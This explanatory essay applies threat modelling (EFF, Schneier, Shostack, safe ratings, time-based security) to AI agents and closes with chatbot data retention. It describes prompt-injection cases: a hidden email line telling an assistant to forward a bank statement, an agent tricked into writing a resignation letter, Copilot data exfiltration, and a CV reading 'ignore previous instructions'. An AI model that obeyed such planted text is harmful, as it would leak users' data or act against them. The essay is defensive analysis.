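# Weighing security against usefulness in AI agents with threat modelling

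## Why a more useful agent is harder to secure

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions for actions such as reading mail, opening a web page or making a payment. An agent becomes more useful as its owner gives it more data, more tools and more freedom to act without asking, but each of these also helps anyone else who manages to steer it. No known safeguard removes that danger, so people who build or use agents have to decide how much of it to accept. Security engineers make such decisions using threat modelling, which means working out what needs protecting and from whom, how likely and how bad a loss would be, and how much trouble the protection is worth.

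### From chatbot to agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by adding one token at a time. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes a conversation with the model as a single document that grows as the user adds text and the model continues it. A chatbot is an AI system that does this and takes no action outside the conversation. If it drafts a foolish email, nothing happens until a person sends it.

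Suppose someone connects the chatbot to three tools: one reads the user's inbox, one searches the web and one sends replies. The user asks it to find out whether Friday's train is running and to answer Priya's message about it. The model produces only text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself, but it can write a request to run the mail tool in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model picks up the request, fetches Priya's message and pastes it at the end of the document. The model continues from there, requests a web search, gets the results in the same way, and then requests that the third tool send a reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing in nearly these terms, as models that act for people by calling tools in a loop.

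The assistant's output now has effects in the world. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) points out that an agent in business software is no longer only generating text once it can issue refunds and change databases. The input changes too, which is easier to overlook. In a chatbot conversation the user typed or pasted most of what the model reads, whereas the mail assistant reads whatever strangers send the user or website owners publish. Such material is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator (the organisation that runs it) could have written.

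### How prompt injection works

An attacker sends the user an email that looks like a newsletter. The attacker has hidden an instruction at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The next morning, the user asks her assistant to summarise her unread mail, and the software fetches the newsletter and pastes its full text into the document, including the hidden instruction.

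The model then continues a single sequence of tokens that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the attacker's line. Training makes a continuation that serves the user likely, but it has also made the model good at carrying out instructions, and the attacker's line is worded as one. If the model outputs a request to forward the bank statement, the surrounding software runs it, because this assistant is allowed to forward mail. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone places text in untrusted content and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user.

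A developer can label the newsletter as information only. This may well help, but the label is just more tokens in the same sequence, and *Agentic AI and Security* points out that nothing guarantees the model will follow it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI had trained a second AI system to look for such attacks, and it found one that starts with an email planted in the user's inbox. The email tells the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and writes the resignation instead. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the agent. The automated attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot do, so the demonstration is evidence that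 such attacks are possible but little evidence of how common they are.

Outsiders have nonetheless managed comparable things. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a hidden prompt in a message take control when the user made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. Copilot would then search for private data and hide it in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security firm Barracuda had found fraudulent emails written to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. This is a vendor's finding about attempts, and it doesn't show how often they succeed.

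### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written program takes the surname a visitor types into a web form and inserts it directly into a command, such as one to look up the customer with that name. If a malicious visitor types SQL instead of a surname, the database treats the combined text as one command, and the visitor can copy or alter the whole database.

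Parameterised queries fully solve this problem wherever programmers use them. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before filling the blank, so it treats anything in the blank as a name to look up, even if the visitor typed valid SQL.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for language models, a mistake he had seen experienced web security people make. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This looks like SQL injection because data is passing for a command,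 but the model has no equivalent of the blank that holds data in a database query. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model processes all text by predicting the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or mark for it which parts are data, but on David C's account they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

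David C instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who has compromised one minor tool in the agent's workflow gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Engineers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that the people responsible for it should work on making attacks rarer and less damaging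 instead of looking for a repair.

*Risk* combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. A mail assistant that strangers can trick into sending one rude reply a year carries less risk than one they can trick into sending out one tax return a year. *Residual risk* is what remains once the chosen safeguards are in place. If the user approves every outgoing message, the residual risk includes the chance that she approves a bad one in a hurry. David C holds that prompt injection will always leave some residual risk, and that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the system may be a poor place for a language model. To estimate the damage, he suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

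The claim that nobody can remove the risk rests on how present models work, and David C hedges it ("may never", "a good chance"). Christodorescu and colleagues treat the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, and think it may be impossible to build provable defences on top of a model that behaves probabilistically. OpenAI, which would gain commercially from saying otherwise, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likens it to scams against people. A new kind of model could change this, but nobody choosing an agent's permissions today can count on one.

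Users sometimes want an agent to act on what it reads, so an agent that ignored every request in its reading would be safe from injection but a poor assistant. Better engineering would not obviously remove this difficulty. If Priya's message asks for the answer to go to her work address, a good assistant sends it there. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a report of a software fault, finds that the fault depends on a second one, and summarises both. Even the instructions for a tool are outside text, and the agent can't use the tool unless they influence it. These cases differ from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

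### Every permission serves two parties

If the mail assistant can read the whole mailbox instead of only today's messages, it can tell the user what she agreed with her landlord in March, but an attacker who steers it can also get the landlord's letters. Letting it send replies without asking saves the user an interruption, but also removes an obstacle for the attacker. The mail server receives each request to send a message under the user's name, whatever text prompted the model to make it. The designer therefore has no simple way to give the user a power without also giving it to whoever is steering the assistant. *Usefulness*, which research papers call utility, measures the benefit by how much of the user's legitimate work the agent completes. An assistant that properly handles 45 of 50 messages is more useful than one that handles 30.

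Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) state in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that more autonomy and capability make an agent more useful but inherently harder to keep safe. They consider two ways to avoid this trade-off and find both inadequate.

One defence is to have ordinary software, outside the model, enforce fixed restrictions. In Google's example, a rule blocks any purchase above $500 and requires the user's confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. The rule holds even if an attacker has misled the model, and engineers can test it. But simple rules take little account of context. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be sending a colleague the summary the user asked for, or it may be following a hidden instruction in the document to steal data. A simple rule has to allow both or forbid both, and forbidding both makes the agent less useful.

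The other is to rely on the model's own judgement, which can often tell those two cases apart, but nobody can promise that it always will. Testers measure this risk with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. For example, if 3 of 200 planted emails get the assistant to leak something, the rate is 1.5 per cent. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a check which correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time leaves 1 per cent for attackers to exploit, and sending more emails takes little effort. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would give the attacker about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and improve their chances, though failures can also expose them to anyone watching the logs.

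Google's approach combines fixed rules, which limit the damage, with the model's judgement, which handles what the rules cannot express. Díaz and colleagues base their argument for the trade-off on how agents work, not on measurements, so their paper doesn't show how much a particular restriction reduces usefulness. *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, treats the paper as a high-level threat model and welcomes it, but complains that it leaves unclear which protections Google provides and which its customers must add. This matters for the trade-off because a protection will be missing if Google and its customers each leave it to the other.

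### When security costs nothing, or pays

The most common exception to the trade-off is removing permissions that no task uses, which makes an agent more secure without making it less useful. *Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An assistant summarising mail, for example, can read messages but not send them. Many agents start with far more access than they need. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies mention calendar assistants that can see everybody's meetings when they need only those of the person asking, and email assistants that can write to any inbox in the organisation. OpenAI similarly recommends running the Atlas agent logged out of websites unless the task requires a login.

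Ordinary software can be secured further than an agent can before it becomes less useful. The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its task from the user, who may change it in the next sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on a fault report and then to summarise it, two tasks that need different permissions. Wiping the agent's working text and restarting with new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned so far.

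Some safeguards make an agent more useful. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting a job into stages, each with its own narrow access, and adds that models also work better with less text to process at once. For long jobs, it advises running the agent in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, and reviewing the result afterwards. A user who would never leave an agent alone with her own computer may leave it alone in a container for an hour, so the restriction gives the agent some freedom, though how much varies a good deal between isolation designs. Google applied similar reasoning in its demonstration of a customer support agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the designers assumed that someone could manipulate the agent and put checks on its actions outside the model. With such checks, a shop might reasonably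 let an agent handle refunds that it would otherwise leave to staff.

These exceptions are a good reason to distrust anyone who uses the trade-off to excuse a sloppy design, but the trade-off still exists. Once unused permissions have been removed and the agent is sensibly confined, the next permission will again help both the user and anyone who hijacks the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports interim advice from August 2026 in which the NCSC told organisations to keep checking whether an agent's autonomy is still in proportion to the risk they are willing to bear. Organisations differ in how much risk they will accept. ASD's ACSC and its partners would limit agents to low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which, taken literally, rules out an assistant that reads a person's mail. OpenAI, by contrast, offers an agent that works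 in the user's own browser with the user's own data, and asks users to stay logged out where they can.

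## The questions to ask, and what locks and safes teach about answering them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that works on digital privacy and free speech, publishes *Your Security Plan*, a guide to threat modelling for people without technical training. It contains six questions, which the EFF applies first to a house and then to computers. The questions help people make educated guesses about what matters to them and what is likely to happen, as householders already do. The EFF doesn't claim that the questions have right answers.

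### Six questions about a house

A householder starts by listing what she wants to protect. The EFF suggests jewellery, electronics, financial documents, passports and photographs. Each is an *asset*, meaning something whose loss, exposure or misuse would matter. She then asks who might harm these assets. The EFF's examples are burglars, roommates and guests. An *adversary* is a person or body that could harm an asset on purpose or through carelessness, so a roommate who forgets to lock up is one. Naming adversaries early can save money on protections that wouldn't stop them. A better front-door lock does nothing about a roommate, who has the key, and a locked drawer that keeps out a curious guest would hardly delay a burglar.

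She also needs to know how bad a loss would be and how likely it is. She can replace a television, particularly if she has insurance, but not the only print of a photograph. A loss might also hurt other people, for example if the stolen documents were theirs. To judge the likelihood, she considers whether the neighbourhood has a history of burglaries and how far she trusts the people who come and go. Some events are possible but hardly worth planning for. The EFF points out that a building is much more likely to collapse in San Francisco, where earthquakes are common, than in Stockholm. The EFF uses "risk" to mean only this likelihood, not the damage.

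With these answers she can decide how much trouble protection is worth. She could buy a safe or a better lock, or rent a box at the bank and have to go there whenever she wants her necklace. The EFF suggests that she may not want to spend much on a lock if her possessions are valuable but break-ins are rare. If break-ins are common, it favours the best lock on the market and perhaps a security system. The EFF's last question is who her allies are. Neighbours may notice a stranger at the window, and the people who share the house have to follow the plan, because the locks won't help if one of them leaves the back door open.

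### A parked car and a locked bicycle

EFF's *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)*, a one-page sheet revised in July 2025, starts from what people consider when they park a car or lock a bicycle: how visible their valuables are, how someone could get at them, how likely that is in this area, and whether they could live with the worst outcome. If a driver leaves a laptop on the back seat, the likely adversary is a passer-by who will break a window for something he can see but won't bother with a car that looks empty. Moving the laptop to the boot takes ten seconds and makes theft much less likely. Taking it along is more of a nuisance, but then a thief who breaks into the car can't get it.

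A cyclist can manage with a cheap lock when she leaves an old bicycle outside a bakery for five minutes. The same lock is a poor choice if she leaves a new £2,000 bicycle at a railway station overnight, because a thief has more to gain and hours to work. She could buy a heavier lock, take out insurance, or ride the old bicycle to the station instead. The last option is easy to overlook because nobody sells it as a security product.

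The sheet asks about likelihood before consequences and the longer guide asks about it after, but the order doesn't matter because neither answer is much use without the other. It matters more for agents that the EFF lists impersonation, such as someone sending messages from your accounts, among the things to guard against. This has no close equivalent in a house. For someone who uses a mail assistant, the authority to act in her name is an asset, and it may be worth more than anything in the mailbox.

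### What Schneier and Shostack add

The EFF asks one question about how much trouble to take over protection. Security expert Bruce Schneier breaks it into five steps in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), which the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Fear* page quotes at length. The steps are to name the assets, identify the risks to them, ask how well a proposed safeguard reduces those risks, ask what other risks it causes, and count its costs and trade-offs. The safeguard is worth having if the reduction in risk outweighs the new risks and costs combined.

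The EFF has no counterpart to the fourth step. Schneier holds that most safeguards cause new security problems, and that the trick is to make sure the new problems are smaller than the old ones. *Review of Beyond Fear* repeats two of his examples. Airport checkpoints produce long queues, and Schneier observes that such a queue would be the best place in the airport to set off a bomb. His other example is a face-recognition system at a football stadium. Even if it were 99.9 per cent effective, it would wrongly pick out 75 people at every game and find a real terrorist once in 133 games. That makes about 10,000 false alarms for each real one, and the guards would soon learn to ignore the system. (An agent that asks its user to approve every step invites the same reaction.)

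*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) surveys safes from the viewpoint of a computer security researcher. A safe lock with a hundred marks on its dial and a three-number combination appears to offer a million possibilities, but the mechanism tolerates small dialling errors, and the least precise locks that the main American standard permits have only about 51,200 usable combinations. Manufacturers know that owners choose badly, so they advise against combinations that look too regular. An owner of one of these locks who follows typical advice has 22,330 left to choose from. The advice removes more than half of the combinations a thief would have had to try, although it may still be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have used a birthday.

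Schneier and the EFF differ somewhat on extreme dangers. The EFF accepts that many people will find certain threats intolerable however unlikely they are. Schneier rejects the argument that an attack would be so terrible that we must do everything in our power to prevent it, and wants the trade-offs weighed even then. The two positions are compatible if the person who cannot tolerate a threat gives up the activity that exposes her to it, instead of adding more and more protection. Schneier also wants to know whose trade-off it is. A company that sells an agent gains from making it convenient, while the customer bears much of the loss from a hijacked mailbox.

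Engineers tend to ask such questions as a team, while they are still designing the system. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024), a consultant who earlier led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, gives them four questions to ask in order. The first is "What are we working on?" The team then asks what could go wrong, decides how to respond, and finally checks whether it has done the job well. Shostack worked on the wording between 2006 and 2014 and discourages people from changing it. Changing the first question to "What are we building?", for instance, can lead a team to re-examine everything it has ever made, including parts that would now be expensive to alter.

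Shostack's third question lets a team mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. A team can also decide not to do something. In his example, it doesn't collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up, because it would have to protect images it never uses again. The Shostack + Friends Blog finds answers to the first two questions in Google's paper on agents, which contains diagrams of the system and names two main dangers: harmful or unauthorised actions, and the disclosure of private data. Shostack sells training in the method, and his white paper supports it with experience but no measurements of whether teams that use it build safer systems.

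| EFF | Schneier | Shostack |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | 1. The assets | What are we working on? |
| From whom; how bad a loss would be; how likely it is | 2. The risks to the assets | What can go wrong? |
| How much trouble to take | 3. How well the safeguard works; 4. what new risks it causes; 5. what it costs | What are we going to do about it? |
| Who can help | No separate step | No separate question |
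| No separate question, but regular review of the plan | No separate step | Did we do a good job? |

The match is approximate, since a team can describe what it is working on without saying which parts are valuable. The sections below follow the EFF's questions, which suit both a person deciding whether to use an agent and a company building one. They cover consequences before adversaries, because an agent's access limits the damage any attacker can do.

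### How a safe's rating describes the remaining risk

Telling a householder to buy a good lock leaves open how good it has to be. Safe makers can be more exact. According to Blaze, anyone can get into any safe eventually, but safes differ in how long this takes, what resources it requires and what evidence it leaves.

In the United States, the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) sorts safes into classes on this basis. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) includes the common classes TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for tool, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary, with its pauses and changes of equipment, takes much longer. Testers use common hand tools, including electric ones, for TL-15, and add power saws and abrasive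 cutting wheels for TL-30. In both classes they attack only the door and front face. UL (2009) lists stronger classes, up to one for safes that resist tools, torches and explosives for an hour on all six sides. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a more basic test for home gun safes, in which one technician attacks with common hand tools for five minutes.

A rating of this kind is in effect a statement of residual risk. The buyer of a TL-30 safe knows that burglars with the right saws and enough time will get in, and sooner if they can reach the back. She buys it because she doesn't expect them to have the time.

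Insurers then match the rating to the value inside. Safe and Vault Store, drawing on its conversations with American insurers, gives rough limits of $100,000 for the contents of a TL-15 safe and $195,000 for a TL-30, or $200,000 and $375,000 with a monitored alarm. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? lists cash limits for the European grades in *Should you choose a digital or key-operated safe?*, from £6,000 for grade 0 to £150,000 for grade 6. The limits for jewellery are ten times as high, presumably because a thief can spend cash at once and at face value. Individual policies vary, but an owner can use these figures to look up roughly how much protection a given value calls for.

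Blaze treats the ratings as a way to compare safes, not as guarantees. He notes that testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market, so the times look alarmingly short. Some containers that the US government approves for secret papers are rated at zero minutes against force, though a burglar might need an hour or more to open one in practice. But a tool that nobody had thought of at the time of the test could make the real time much shorter than the rating.

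A steel rating also doesn't help if the lock is easier to beat. Most commercial safes have a type of lock that a practised person can often open in 30 to 60 minutes by feeling for small irregularities as the dial turns. This leaves no trace, and the burglar can spread the work over several visits.

### Protection time, detection time and response time

The figures for alarms may seem odd, since an alarm adds nothing to the steel but nearly doubles the sum an insurer will cover. The reason is that a safe only has to hold out until help comes. Winn Schwartau, who calls this approach time-based security, writes the condition as

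P > D + R

where P is the protection time (how long the barriers hold), D is the detection time (how long it takes for someone to learn of the attack) and R is the response time (how long it then takes to stop it). The magazine Peer to Peer (2025) gives the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take another five to arrive. The bank's vault has to resist for more than seven minutes.

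An example in the US Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a guide to electronic security systems, shows why the position of the sensor matters. An intruder needs about 9 seconds to climb the fence, a minute to cross open ground, a minute and a half to break into the building, three minutes to get through a hardened inner door and three more to do his work in the room. The total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. Suppose the guards arrive five minutes after the alarm. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm once he is over it, D + R is 5 minutes 9 seconds, and they catch him with three and a half minutes to spare. If the only sensor is a motion detector in the inner room, the alarm doesn't sound until 5 minutes 39 seconds have passed. The guards arrive at 10 minutes 39 seconds, two minutes too late, although the fence and doors are the same. For this reason, another Department of Defense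 handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, counts delays only from the first point of detection.

Governments use the same reasoning to set rules. In the United States, *§ 2001.43 Storage* of the Code of Federal Regulations lets an agency keep Top Secret papers in an approved container with an alarm if guards can arrive within 15 minutes. If the papers are in an open storage area without further layers of security around it, guards must arrive within five minutes. For Secret papers outside an approved container or vault, an alarm with a 30-minute response is enough.

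An alarm is of little use when the response is slow. The insurer Chubb describes a couple who were out at dinner when their security provider told them their burglar alarm had sounded. They went home immediately, but thieves had already broken a window and carried off a 400-pound safe from an upstairs bedroom. The safe held cash, documents and more than two dozen pieces of jewellery, and the loss came to $1.1 million. By collecting their valuables in one box that thieves could carry, the owners had created a new risk of the kind Schneier warns about.

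The barriers may also provide no protection time. In Schwartau's example, robbers smash a jewellery shop's ordinary window and have about two minutes before the police arrive, so the shop's only defence is to detect and react quickly. He thought computer networks were in much the same position. He argued that nobody could measure how long their protection would last, so defenders should rely on it less and focus on shortening the time an intruder has to do damage.

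### Two principles that computers fit imperfectly

Computer scientists had noticed this difficulty much earlier. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems, including least privilege. They then discussed two more from physical security, which they wrote apply "only imperfectly to computer systems".

The principle of *work factor* is to compare the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. This works when an attacker can only try one possibility after another. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing them all at a terminal, at ten seconds each, would need about 53 days, so such a password might be good enough. A computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. But Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that many computer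 protections are logically impossible to defeat by systematic trial. An attacker instead waits for the hardware to fail or looks for a mistake in the program, and nobody can estimate reliably how long that will take. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, teams of testers in the early 1970s had repeatedly broken into systems by finding such flaws, and there was too little experience to estimate the effort required.

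*Compromise recording* means making sure the owner finds out about a loss the mechanism didn't prevent. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. That can be enough if the cabinet holds a military plan, because the army can draw up another. They objected that a break-in to a computer usually damages nothing physical, and that a clever intruder can undo his changes, including those to the records that would have exposed him.

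Work factor is at least as hard to apply to a language model as it was to the computers of 1975. An attacker searches for wording that the model will follow, and may find it in ten minutes or never. An attack success rate doesn't show how much effort a new attacker would need. Recording works rather better, because ordinary software outside the model can log every tool call and keep the log where the agent cannot alter it. The log shows what the agent did, but not necessarily whose instructions it was following. This is why the logs looked normal in the hypothetical case of a hijacked purchasing agent that ASD's ACSC and its partners described.

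### Where the comparison with agents holds

No protection is perfect, for agents or for safes, and the sensible response is similar in both cases. Blaze admires safe locks because their designers assume the parts will be imprecise and make a lock that works anyway. He contrasts this with software security research that aims to eliminate every dangerous bug, and suggests that programmers might do better to build systems that tolerate errors. David C's advice to make prompt injection rarer and less damaging applies the same idea to models.

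Matching protection to value also applies to agents. An assistant that looks up train times needs less protection than one that can pay its user's bills, just as the old bicycle needs less than the new one. The lesson about steel and locks applies too. A company that spends a year hardening its agent against hidden text in email has gained little if an attacker can put the same text in a calendar invitation that nobody checks.

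The time condition is useful, even though its results are uncomfortable. A mail assistant that finds a hidden instruction can forward a bank statement within seconds, and its user may not notice until the next day, if at all. P is then close to zero and D is a day or more. Slowing the action down is one way to satisfy the condition. If a bank holds every payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, and the user checks her pending payments at least every 14 hours and needs five minutes to cancel one, she can stop any fraudulent payment that she recognises before it goes through. A similar hold on outgoing mail would protect the bank statement, but the assistant could no longer tell Priya in time whether Friday's train is running.

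### Where it fails

A burglar has to do the work again at every house. Blaze sees this as a main difference from computers, where an attack that takes few resources and carries little risk can bring in a lot and is easy to repeat. A prompt injection is a piece of text, so copying it takes almost no effort. Earlier software attacks showed how fast copies can spread. Schneier (2003), in *The Speed of Security*, cites the Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. Most prompt injections don't spread by themselves, but someone with a working one can send it to a large number of people in an afternoon.

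The rule about value is weaker when an attack is easy to copy. Suppose an attacker needs a week to find a wording that works, and values that week at £2,000. He wouldn't spend it on a single mailbox worth £50 to him. But if he sends the text to 100,000 mailboxes and it works on one in a thousand, he makes £5,000. (These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any attack that is hard to devise and easy to send.) So the owner of a dull mailbox can't rely on attackers preferring a better one, as the owner of an old bicycle can with thieves. The EFF's question about burglaries in the neighbourhood also means much less here, because an attacker anywhere in the world can email her.

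Attackers can also practise in private. Someone who wants to attack a widely sold assistant can open his own account, send himself hundreds of messages and refine the wording until the assistant obeys, so the victim sees only the final version. Safe-breakers can practise too, and Blaze describes the cutaway locks they can learn on. But individual locks differ, and some expensive safes have extra locking devices in random places, so opening one safe doesn't reveal exactly where to drill the next. The burglar must still do the real job at the owner's premises, at some risk of being caught.

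An attack that works on the attacker's own copy may also work on everyone else's, because they all use the same model. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, since a mistake in it can harm them all. A popular language model is such a mechanism on a very large scale. Users give their assistants different instructions and permissions, though, so an attack that succeeds on one may fail on another. Sharing also helps the defence, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can correct a weakness for all its customers at once. A safe maker can't do that for safes already in people's homes. Slammer used a flaw for which a patch existed, but many administrators had not installed it. Customers of a hosted agent don't have that problem. However, each correction makes earlier test results a less reliable guide to the current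 product.

The comparison fails most seriously because an agent holds its own keys. A safe can't open itself, whatever a burglar says to it. An agent needs access to the mailbox or the bank account to do its job, and an attacker can talk it into using that access for him. In this respect it is more like a house-sitter who might open the door to a caller with a plausible story, except that a story that fools one agent can fool thousands of others on the same day. A user who doubts an agent's judgement can still limit its access, just as a householder can take her jewellery to the bank and give the house-sitter only the front-door key.

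## What a user puts at risk by typing into a chatbot

A chatbot can't forward mail or make a payment, so its user mainly has to protect the information she types. Suppose she writes: "The biopsy was clear, but the hospital wants me off work for six more weeks. Help me tell my manager, Tom Reed." The provider now has part of her medical history and her manager's name, along with the email address she signed up with.

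People also tell a chatbot things they would leave out of a form or a search box, such as why they are asking. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with HIV, whose conversation might reveal the diagnosis and that the infection came from injecting drugs.

### Where the message goes

Most popular chatbots run on the provider's computers, so the user loses control of her message as soon as she sends it. OpenAI stores chats on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. If she deletes a chat, OpenAI promises to erase it within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details from the chat and separated it from her account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

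Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves details from one conversation and adds them to later ones. If a user mentions an illness and asks for holiday ideas a month later, she may get suggestions suited to someone who is recovering. This is useful, but it can carry information further than she expects. King and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT can draw on memories when it writes queries for outside search companies, so a detail from one chat may leave OpenAI's systems during another.

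People may read the message too. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to look at chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help a user with a problem, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It restricts and logs this access. Google has reviewers read some chats with its Gemini chatbot. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but this doesn't remove Tom Reed's name, which is in the message itself. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw.

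The provider may also use the conversation to train a later model. A model stays the same after its training ends, and the company trains a new one some months later. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, says in Feedforward's *Navigating AI Risks* (2025) that people mistakenly think a chatbot learns whatever they tell it and could repeat it to someone else half an hour later. The new model, however, could memorise some of the text. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which researchers extracted personal details from language models with specially written prompts. King and colleagues say research suggests the risk isn't zero, but nobody can tell a user how likely this is for her message, because it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of a single piece of training data.

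An attacker who breaks into the provider's systems could get everything it still holds, so the retention period partly determines how bad a breach would be. Someone who has five chats a day has about 150 in storage if the provider deletes them after 30 days, and about 2,700 if it keeps them for 18 months. Courts have also ordered providers to hand over chats, and users have accidentally published theirs by sharing links to them.

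### What the providers offered in late 2026

King and colleagues compared six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, they have nearly 90 per cent of the US chatbot market. The researchers read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its privacy policies didn't mention training and the researchers had to rely on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them. Business customers were usually exempt from training by default. King and colleagues object that consumers have to look for the same privacy and may not be able to get it.

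The table gives the later terms of three of these companies. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and related help pages from August to December 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying Q&A from October, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as it stood in July.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumers' chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts; the user can turn it off | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | If the user allows it in the settings |
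| How long ordinary chats last | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if she allows training |
| Main exceptions | Chats already separated from the account; security and legal reasons | Chats that reviewers have read: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | Chats flagged for breaking the rules: up to 2 years; feedback: 5 years |
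| Temporary chats | No training; up to 30 days | No training; 72 hours | No training on "incognito" chats |
| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate terms may apply | Separate terms |

Turning off training is one of the few safeguards that don't make a chatbot less useful. The user gets the same answers and, in ChatGPT, keeps her chat history. A temporary chat is slightly less useful because she can't return to it unless she saves it, which makes it an ordinary chat. Other people may still read a temporary chat. Google uses such chats to protect itself, its users and the public, and human reviewers may help with this.

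The opt-outs also have gaps. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user clicks the thumbs-down button under an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation even if she has opted out. With Gemini, feedback can include the last 24 hours of her chats. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, and there are separate controls for voice conversations and for the working environments of Codex, its coding agent. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" mostly keeps ordinary typed chats out of training, but a user may reasonably think it covers everything.

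Meta went further than the others in using chats for advertising. From 16 December 2025, it was due to use conversations with Meta AI to choose the content and advertisements people see. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could opt out only by not using the chatbot, though Meta excluded sensitive topics such as health and politics and, for the time being, the EU, the UK and South Korea. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) worried that the chatbot might start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target, but she offered no evidence that Meta was doing this. Google, by contrast, stated in October 2026 that it didn't use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users if this changed. OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT but says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers.

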